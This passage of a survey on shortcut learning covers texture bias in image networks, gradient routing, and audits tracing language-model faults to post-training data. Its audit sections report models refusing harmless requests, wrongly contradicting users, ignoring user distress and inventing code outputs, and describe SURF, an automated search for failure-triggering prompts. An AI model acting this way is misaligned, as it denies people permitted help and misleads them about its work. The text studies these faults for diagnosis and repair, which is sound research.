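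Texture predicts the labels of ordinary ImageNet photographs very well. A modified ResNet-50 could only use patches of 9×9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. When trained and tested on ImageNet, it included the right class in its top five guesses for 70.0% of test images. When trained and tested on the redrawn images, it did so for 10.0%.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape, using pictures of a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Networks trained to name the large letter became at least as accurate as networks trained to name the small one. The researchers therefore looked for the cause of texture bias in how networks learn from ImageNet, changing one part of the training at a time.

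| Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in place of convolution | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| Central crops of each photograph in place of random ones | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Random colour distortion, blur and noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| The same distortions made stronger, with larger crops and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |

Replacing every convolution with attention had little effect on shape bias, but altering the training images (data augmentation) had a large effect. Other architectures also had much lower shape biases than the strongest augmentation produced. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%.

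Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that the apparent effect of the training objective on shape bias disappeared when they controlled for augmentation. SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training on labels. Ordinary training reached 40.4% with the same strong augmentation that SimCLR uses.

These changes shift a network's preference between two cues, but the network still depends on both. At a shape bias of 62.2%, more than a third of the answers that match one of the cues still match the texture. The strongest augmentation also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%. The ResNet-50 trained on redrawn images was more robust than the ordinary one to almost every kind of image distortion, but less robust to blurring. For some tasks, such as sorting fabric samples,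 texture is the more useful cue.

A texture-biased network may also encode more information about shape than its classifications suggest. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier on one of its last layers. This classifier identified the shape in 66.2% of the cue-conflict images, compared with about 6% for guessing.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

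Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared CNNs, MLPs and ViTs in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. They added a white square of 4×4 pixels to every training image in four standard datasets, in a different place for each class. All three architectures scored almost perfectly on test images with the square and much worse on images without it. CNNs lost the least accuracy and ViTs the most, so convolution reduced dependence on a shortcut based on location but did not prevent it.

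The shortcut may have suited ViTs unusually well, because positional encodings directly indicate where the square is. In a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) report that ViTs without positional encodings performed much more like CNNs. The paper's summary describes these ViTs as especially susceptible, which is the opposite of its results and conclusion. A ranking of architectures based on this shortcut might not apply to a shortcut based on colour or texture.

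Training settings also complicate the comparison. In Suhail and colleagues' experiments, high learning rates made models depend more on the square. But Puli and colleagues got their best ERM result on CelebA with a high learning rate, though they also used strong weight decay.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares three CNNs and two ViTs on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs. In the ISIC training images, coloured patches appear next to 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For the test, the researchers inserted patches into images of malignant lesions. A network that uses the patch as a sign of a benign lesion will miss those cancers.

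| Network | Type | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 46% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 63% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | CNN | 70% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 65% | 16% |
| DeiT | ViT | 66% | 12% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, whose results differed very little. The ViTs did better than two of the CNNs on Waterbirds but worse than all of them on ISIC, so a designer could not choose the safer type of network without knowing the shortcut. Average accuracy would not have helped, because every network scored between 83% and 86% on ISIC. All five networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Le and colleagues did not tune the networks' settings for worst-group accuracy, so the differences may not be due to architecture alone.

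They also made the reverse comparison, keeping ResNet-18 and the size of the Waterbirds training set fixed while changing the share of each kind of bird that appeared on the mismatched background.

| Share on the mismatched background | Accuracy on waterbirds on land |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 84% |

Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNeXt, the best of the five networks, raised worst-group accuracy on the original data by 24 points. Raising the share of mismatched backgrounds from 5% to 25%, with the network unchanged, added 28 points. Accuracy varied by 62 points across the full range of data mixtures. For this shortcut, the data had the larger effect, but the choice of network also had a substantial effect.

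### Where the shortcut is in the network

Le and colleagues also retrained the last layer of two networks on balanced ISIC data, as in DFR. ResNet-18 rose from 37% to 71% on the worst group, and ViT-B/16 rose from 16% to 76%. The ranking reversed, so performance before retraining was a poor guide to how well the two networks could be corrected with group labels.

To find out whether the shortcut was confined to particular neurons, they gave each neuron in the layer before the output a **spurious score**. They used a standard technique to map the parts of an image that most affected the neuron, then calculated the share of that area on the patch or background. The score is this share averaged over 50 training images, and ranges from 0 if the neuron never responds to the region containing the shortcut to 1 if it responds only to that region.

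In the ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently responded to the patch and others to the lesion, while those in between switched from image to image. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. In the ViT, the neurons responded to more scattered areas, and Le and colleagues could not find a clear set specific to the shortcut. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports a similar contrast. Keeping just 50 selected neurons of a ResNet-50 improved worst-group accuracy, but DINOv2, a large pretrained ViT, had no distinctive spurious neurons.

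Last-layer retraining barely changed the average spurious score, which went from 0.40 to 0.39 in ResNet-18 and from 0.23 to 0.26 in the ViT. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining works by combining the neurons differently and leaves the shortcut in the network. In Qiu and colleagues' artificial tasks, the shortcut had its own neurons, and retraining could reduce the weights on them. In photographs, many neurons seem to respond to both the shortcut and the intended feature.

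Removing connections throughout the network can reduce reliance on shortcuts further. The pruning method PruSC removed 48% of ResNet-18's connections, which raised its worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 73% and lowered the average spurious score to 0.18. However, pruning can remove useful information along with the shortcut. In another experiment, Le and colleagues removed the connections that ResNet-18 used for benign lesions with patches. The patch then had little effect on the model's predictions, but accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to 49%.

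It is also hard to know which layers to repair. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on biased and clean data and found that no single layer was responsible for shortcut learning. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the intended feature. The paper concludes that a repair aimed at particular layers should be designed for a specific dataset and architecture.

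### The case that the data matter most

James Betker, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 essay, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, that models trained on the same dataset for long enough converge to much the same behaviour, whatever their architecture. He based this on his impressions from training many generative models, and the essay provides no measurements that others could check.

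Better evidence comes from research on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions. OpenAI trained the original versions on 400 million image–caption pairs, and they handled new kinds of images much better than earlier models. CLIP differed from those models in several ways, so the reason for the improvement was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

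**Effective robustness** is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. For example, models trained on ImageNet typically score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, so a model that scores 75% on ImageNet is expected to score 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

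To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images and captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The captions did not increase effective robustness.

They next used a dataset of about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training produces robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one class name. Its average accuracy on the shifted test sets was 18.8%, compared with 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. So the model became robust by training on these images, even though it learned almost nothing from the language.

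Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training images, the architecture and the model size by citing earlier work rather than running new experiments. That work included experiments in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues' test sets contained sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions, which change many things at once, so a model can do well on them and still depend on a particular shortcut.

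#### Similar phases in different language models

If the data determine behaviour, different kinds of language model trained on the same text should make similar predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this with 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of pretraining. They recorded the probability that each snapshot gave to particular words in more than 110,000 natural sentences, and compared it with three simple quantities:

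- how common the word is;
- how often it follows the preceding few words in the training text (its n-gram probability, where n is the length of the whole sequence);
- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

The models went through the same phases. Their predictions at first mainly followed word frequency, then moved towards the probabilities of longer sequences (up to five words, the longest measured) before the pattern began to stabilise. A weighted sum of word frequency, five-word probability and similarity explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions early in training, and at least half of it at every later point.

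Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 steps, the models' predictions always had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. This supports Betker's view fairly well, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly. A high correlation over ordinary sentences could also hide differences on the unusual inputs that expose shortcuts.

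But the same phases appeared in models trained on a different dataset, so features peculiar to either dataset cannot explain them. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the main cause is the task of predicting the next word. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the importance of architecture than for the importance of the dataset.

### Whether larger models depend less on shortcuts

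In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted animal photographs by background and, for each animal, chose two backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly. Other CLIP models, including ones with different architectures and training data, were also less accurate on the harder backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet were much less affected. This comparison favours the ImageNet models because the researchers chose the backgrounds for causing problems in CLIP, but it suggests that shortcuts differ between training sets.

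In the same study, larger CLIP models depended less on the backgrounds, as did models trained on higher-quality data. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that size does not affect CLIP's effective robustness. Effective robustness discounts any improvement expected from higher ordinary accuracy, and a larger model may depend less on backgrounds partly because it is more accurate in general.

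Results on the effect of size are inconsistent for smaller image networks. In experiments by Le and colleagues, ResNet-50, which has more layers than ResNet-18, did 17 points better than ResNet-18 on the worst group in Waterbirds but 15 points worse on ISIC. In experiments on artificial data by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, deeper networks were more biased towards the more available feature.

Michaelov and colleagues studied language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. During training, the predictions of larger models moved further away from simple word frequency, but these models still gave common words more probability than the preceding words justified. Greater size thus seems to have reduced dependence on this crude pattern, but it also allows a model to learn more complicated ones, which can be shortcuts too.

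### Architectures and training designed for control

Researchers have designed some architectures specifically to reduce reliance on shortcuts, whereas standard architectures affect it by accident. In 2022, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan introduced OccamNets, whose design biases them toward a simpler explanation for each example. An OccamNet can give its answer at any of several depths. Training encourages it to use the earliest exit that is good enough for each image and to base its answer on fewer parts of the image, but it can still use its full depth when an image requires it. Training needs only class labels. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan report that OccamNets matched or outperformed existing correction methods applied to standard networks, and improved further when combined with those methods.

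A preference for simplicity helps only when the intended feature is simpler than the shortcut, or when the shortcut is spread over much of the image, as backgrounds are. In Shah and colleagues' joined images, the digit was simple and filled only half of the image, so an OccamNet might well rely on it instead of the photograph. The design changes which features the network tends to use, but the designer still needs some reason to think that the change favors the intended feature.

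Gradient routing takes a different approach, by controlling where in the network a model learns something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, start from the fact that ordinary training uses each example to adjust weights throughout the network. Their method blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. If a is the output of part of the network and m is a number between 0 and 1, that part passes on

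m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

stop(a) has the same value as a, so it does not change the network's output, but it blocks the signal that training sends back to earlier weights. An example trains those weights as usual when m is 1, but cannot change them through this part of the network when m is 0. A designer can therefore set m for each example to control which parts of the network learn from it.

In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate network that received only the half for 5–9 could reconstruct those digits, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

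Cloud and colleagues also routed the word "California" to a single number inside a language model with 303 million weights. That number became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" too, although they had not routed those words. They call this effect **absorption**. It may let a designer who labels only some examples of an unwanted ability confine the rest of it to the chosen region. But it makes the method less predictable, since the designer does not choose what else ends up there. Deleting this region to remove California might also damage what the model knows about Texas.

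"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" describes a way to remove an ability from a model by adding extra neurons, routing the unwanted data to them during training and then deleting them. The paper reports that this worked better than removing the unwanted data before training when only part of the data had labels. In a small game, the method put an agent's tendency to seek one kind of square and its tendency to seek another in separate parts of the model, using labels for 1% of the training data. Deleting one of those parts then steered the agent.

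Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves some of a language model's weights for unwanted knowledge and deletes those weights after training. They report that it tolerated labelling errors better than filtering did.

Gradient routing needs fewer labels than Group DRO, but the designer still has to know what to confine and recognise some examples of it. These tests involved material that mostly occurs in separate examples or words. A shortcut and an intended feature often occur together, as the water and the bird do in a Waterbirds image, so routing whole images would not separate them. A designer could try routing photographs of empty landscapes to one region of the network and deleting that region later, but would first have to identify the background as the problem.

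## Audits that trace language model behaviour to training data

A designer has to identify a shortcut before they can route, rebalance or delete the examples behind it. Nobody plants the shortcuts in a real post-training dataset, so an auditor usually has to start from a model's odd behaviour and trace it back to the examples that caused it.

Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a specific behaviour, such as solving maths problems, writing code or refusing harmful requests. These datasets also have accidental features. If most of the formally worded requests in the combined collection happen to be requests for code, a model can learn to treat formal wording as a sign that the user wants code. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) name the problem after these separate chunks of data.

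Two of their examples come from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. When a user asks Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. When a user tells Opus 4.5 that they accidentally locked their son in his room while his friend cried, the model treats the message as an amusing riddle and explains that the boy is a donkey.

An assistant should be able to correct people and solve riddles, but the model does both in the wrong situations. Murray and colleagues note that post-training data include examples of a behaviour in some situations but rarely make clear where it should stop. There may therefore be no single intended feature, whereas in Waterbirds the intended feature is the bird.

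### Searching for misplaced behaviour

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) is a program that Murray and colleagues wrote to find prompts that trigger a behaviour in the wrong place. It only needs to send prompts and read the answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The auditor first writes a rubric, for example one describing what counts as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF then repeats four steps:

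1. It samples up to five prompt attributes from a long list. An attribute is a short description, such as "The query is in Russian".
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all the sampled attributes. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers each prompt, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
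4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and uses them to reweight the attributes for the next round.

If s_j is the score of saved prompt j, the weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = Σ s_j, with the sum taken over the saved prompts that used a

An attribute used in two saved prompts scoring 90 and 80 has a weight of 170. One used in a single prompt scoring 40 has a weight of 40, so the next round samples the first attribute about four times as often. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each tended to settle on different attributes, and stopped when the scores levelled off.

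They searched for five behaviours in several leading models of the time and in the open model Tülu 3. The table gives the share of SURF's 75 final outputs that violated the rubric.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
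| Unneeded maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These figures describe the prompts SURF selected, not how often the models fail in ordinary use. Searches usually levelled off after 5 to 15 rounds, so at typical settings SURF would try between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and return the 75 that scored highest. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means SURF could fill its list with unjustified refusals, not that the model refuses every harmless request. Low figures are also hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues say the models may apply mathematical reasoning more reliably than the other behaviours, or SURF may be worse at finding failures in mathematical reasoning.

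Opus 4.5 helped score the answers and was also one of the models tested, which further weakens the comparison between models. It had the lowest rates of contradictions and refusals, which might partly reflect a bias towards its own answers.

The failures recurred across rewordings and repeated samples. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models reduced the failures considerably but did not eliminate them. Users of the Claude app would therefore see fewer of these failures than developers who send prompts without a system prompt.

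In response to ordinary prompts, Haiku rejected most of the small sums that Murray and colleagues tried. They then asked it whether 2+5=7 using dozens of different wordings, 20 times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is (2+5)=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They could not find a clear pattern, so even someone who knew about the fault would still have had trouble predicting which wordings would trigger it.

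### Tracing a failure to training examples

The training data for these commercial models are not public, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 released all of its post-training data, including about 940,000 supervised fine-tuning examples.

The tool TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) first has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. It then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists, and groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. For instance, "informal tone" and "casual register" are in the same cluster.

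Suppose a model gives a long answer full of code to "Explain mergesort in 10 words or less, no code". TURF then works backwards:

1. One language model describes the answer without seeing the rubric. Another reads the rubric and picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure, such as the one about code. (A single judge that saw the rubric tended to write something useless like "didn't follow instructions".)
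2. TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions from the training data.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions accompanies those responses.
4. It names as the trigger whichever attribute of the failing prompt has the highest count.

In the mergesort example, the cluster for mentioning a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, compared with 312 for mentioning Python and 3 for being in Korean.

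The method's counts do not adjust for how common an attribute is overall, so a cluster covering 80% of all training prompts would get about 800 hits by chance. TURF therefore produces a hypothesis about the cause, which researchers still have to test.

Several of these hypotheses are convincing when checked against the data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to elaborately worded questions unrelated to programming. TURF traced this to prompts with highly formal vocabulary (831 hits). The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. Nobody at Ai2 would have taught that association on purpose, and someone reading the coding examples one by one would probably not notice it.

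A very small share of the training data can be enough to cause a failure. Tülu 3 learned that Ai2 had created it from only 220 prompts, about one in 4,300, and it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. Another failure could be traced with just a keyword search. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and the data contained several examples of an assistant refusing to give technical details of that phone. The model seems to have learned to refuse questions that mention the product rather than requests for confidential information.

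Some of the training data were bad. In one example, a user asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the response is a short story. Tülu 3 learned this behaviour and gave literary replies about 8% of the time when Murray and colleagues asked it simple questions.

### Changing the question but not the problem

A stronger test is to add the suspected trigger to ordinary questions and check whether the behaviour appears, much as in the experiments with planted shortcuts.

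One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets makes up 6.8% of the SFT data. LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of its responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it writes sympy code, it may then invent the output.

Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to problems from another mathematics dataset without changing their content. Tülu 3's use of sympy increased by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the code outputs it invented were often wrong. A developer who tested the model only on plainly formatted problems would have overestimated its accuracy for users who write in LaTeX.

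The habit of inventing outputs survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a program checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones. Although the habit causes wrong answers, rewarding correct answers reinforces it whenever an invented output happens to be right. This training would also have done little to weaken the habit's association with LaTeX if the training problems seldom varied in formatting.

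Murray and colleagues followed other learned associations, such as giving very short answers in Malay, through preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. Some became stronger and some weaker, and the researchers found no way to predict which, but they generally did not disappear. The version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights showed the associations most consistently, but the versions with 70 and 405 billion had learned them as well.

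The other test changed the style of questions. Tülu 3's training data include exercises in extracting information from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and a request for a one-word answer. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, in this style but without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just one word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same changes had little effect on the length or accuracy of answers from Qwen2, another developer's model.

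The Qwen2 result suggests that the rewritten questions were not simply harder. It is weaker evidence that Tülu 3's post-training data caused the drop, because the two models also had different pretraining. Llama 3.1 with different post-training would have been a better comparison.

### Removing and balancing examples

To show that particular training examples cause a fault, researchers have to change those examples and retrain the model. Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3's tendency to reject true statements about inventions.

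Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts, called coconot, that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the training response is that he did not. Tülu 3 learned to give the same kind of reply even when the question named the right inventor, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

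Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these false-invention examples and different numbers of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing the false-invention examples made the models reject fewer true facts, and so did adding the questions about real inventions. The models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time, so at least on this measure they kept the intended behaviour. Leaving out the rest of coconot reduced wrong rejections further. The wrong rejections therefore came partly from the 250 examples and partly from a broader tendency to contradict users, which the models had learned from the other prompts.

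A second ablation examined a harmless quirk of Tülu 3, which tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples have this pattern, and the phrase follows the two-part format in 93% of cases. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from all training examples, the model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without it, how often the model used it depended on the mixture. Dependence on the reward tags in the earlier experiments rose much more abruptly, perhaps because following a tag competed with working out the answer, while adding a closing phrase does not.

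Both ablations used only SFT, while the released Tülu 3 also went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Those stages changed other associations unpredictably, so the size of the improvement could be quite different in a finished model.

### Sentence forms and subject areas

A developer can delete a phrase or a tag from a prompt, but every prompt has some grammatical structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate sentence structures with subject areas. They define a **syntactic template** as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb for "Where is Paris located?" If questions with this structure are nearly always about geography in the training data, a model could answer "France" from the structure and the word "Paris" alone. It might then give the same answer to a question about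 food in Paris with the same structure.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models from Ai2, on 21,606 artificial examples in which each type of fact had its own template. They then changed the wording in different ways and applied each template to facts from another subject area. The table shows the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version. The Paris sentences only illustrate each change, since the training sentences were more abstract.

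| Change to the sentence | Illustration | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

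The large drop in the first row also appeared in the models with 1 and 7 billion weights, whose accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51 respectively. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to rely on the link between structure and subject. They consider the antonym row particularly strong evidence, because accuracy stayed high even though the sentence's meaning had changed.

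The experiment is less clear than these numbers make it look. The researchers wrote neutral training sentences to avoid giving away the subject. One says that the first item has "a fundamental association with" the second, without specifying which association. When one such sentence began with "United Kingdom" and the model completed it with "England", they marked it wrong because they expected "London". The template was one of the few clues to the expected answer, so it is unsurprising that the models used it. Some of the antonyms are also doubtful. The opposite of the sentence above says that the two items "lack a superficial detachment", which means almost the same thing.

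Random words almost always prevented the right answer, even with the original structure, so the model also needed words that made some kind of sense together.

Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with fixed templates that is part of OLMo-2's training data. When the instructions for judging the sentiment of tweets contained synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar templates to 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.84 on familiar templates and 0.81 on unfamiliar ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model had memorised the pairs of questions and answers.

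The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because the researchers could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also did not know which templates each model had associated with which examples, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not. This division is a problem because any model whose accuracy depends on wording would tend to do worse on templates it had already failed. The drop in accuracy therefore shows sensitivity to phrasing, but is not strong evidence that grammatical structure is the reason.

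Shaib and colleagues also report that associations of this kind can weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Checking that a model uses a correlation

Finding a correlation in the data does not establish that the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a procedure, designed for text classifiers, that treats whether the correlation exists and whether the model relies on it as separate questions. Most of the procedure runs without human annotators.

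A language model reads samples of the training data without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation. The program runs every pattern on the data and keeps those whose statistical association with a label also holds in a separate part of the data.

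UNMASK then tests whether the classifier uses the pattern. For a sample of texts that contain the pattern, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes it but should leave the correct label unchanged. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label enough, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

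Ravuru and Srivastava audited models trained on MultiNLI, a dataset in which negation words are a shortcut for contradiction. They first identified patterns statistically, then used edits to test whether each model relied on them. The statistical stage produced ten patterns. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which has a similar architecture and more extensive pretraining. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data, but neither model used it. Someone who audited only the dataset would have ranked that pattern near the top and wrongly predicted that the two models had the same shortcuts.

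A further check applied UNMASK to patterns that it should not confirm as shortcuts. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" correlate strongly with a positive label, but they express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. UNMASK tested 13 such patterns across two datasets and confirmed none of them.

The same lines of code can then sort the training data into groups for a repair. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer of BERT on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier work reached with human-labelled groups. This is an advance on methods that need someone to name the shortcut first. But last-layer retraining did not help on MultiNLI, so correctly identifying a shortcut did not guarantee that a given repair would work.

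Post-training data are harder to audit. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first half of the procedure to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. They found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted the preferred answer in some parts of the collection. They did not test a reward model, so these are only candidate shortcuts, and an apologetic refusal may well be the right answer to a dangerous request.

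UNMASK can only find shortcuts that can be written as a simple test on the text, so it misses those based on tone or topic. The edits can also change more than the intended pattern, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

### Whether a traceable fault is a fixable one

Murray and colleagues find their results reassuring because a fault with an identifiable cause in the data can in principle be fixed. The invention examples support this view, as does an audit of preference data in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026).

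Xiao and Aranguri studied the 378,341 preference pairs that Ai2 used to tune OLMo 2. They represented each pair by how the model's internal activity differed between the preferred and rejected answers, and represented each change in the model's behaviour in the same way. By grouping similar differences, they found several changes in behaviour that nobody had specified in advance, including bold headings, longer replies to greetings and a safety fault. The fault came from pairs in which automatic grading had ranked the wrong answer higher.

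Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs of preferred and rejected answers by their similarity to the fault, then retrained the model with the top-ranked pairs either removed or swapped. Removing the pairs reduced the fault by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, but each test of a repair required another full run of preference tuning, so they tested only this one fault thoroughly.

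Removing the training examples responsible for a trait does not always remove the trait. In an informal June 2026 report, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team studied traits including Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. They fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with responses from another Gemini model, and it acquired the trait. For 734 of the prompts, a response mentioned a date. Replacing the responses to those prompts with ones written by other companies' models removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

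The examples the researchers found were enough to produce the trait, but the model still learned it without them. They suggest that milder versions of the behaviour remained in other responses, or that the model inferred a general character from the rest of the data and filled in the missing trait. They could not determine which. In either case, a designer would need to replace the bad examples with good ones, as Murray and colleagues did with the real inventions.

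SFT data seem a sensible place to look. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties appeared to come from pretraining and SFT combined rather than from reinforcement learning, though the team does not extend this to other models. But TURF could not trace a fault that begins in pretraining.

Auditing a whole data mixture before training is much harder than tracing one known failure. TURF's 25,000 clusters form about 312 million pairs, and a harmful association might involve three or more attributes. Most of the correlations would be harmless or intended, and someone would have to judge which ones were not. Searching a trained model with SURF avoids this, but the auditor first has to describe the kind of failure in the rubric. Xiao and Aranguri's grouping needs no such description, but a person still has to look through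 the groups and recognise a problem.

Outsiders can run SURF on a commercial model, but they would need the developer's training examples to run TURF or retrain on corrected data. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of open models with the necessary datasets, code and intermediate versions. Only Anthropic can find out which training examples were responsible for Haiku's rejected sums.

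## Fine-tuning experiments on containing unwanted generalisation

Murray and colleagues corrected one of Tülu 3's faults by changing its training examples, but developers do not always have better examples. Checking thousands of answers is expensive, and sometimes every available example contains the flaw. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to control what a model learns from imperfect data.

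### A narrow flaw that spreads

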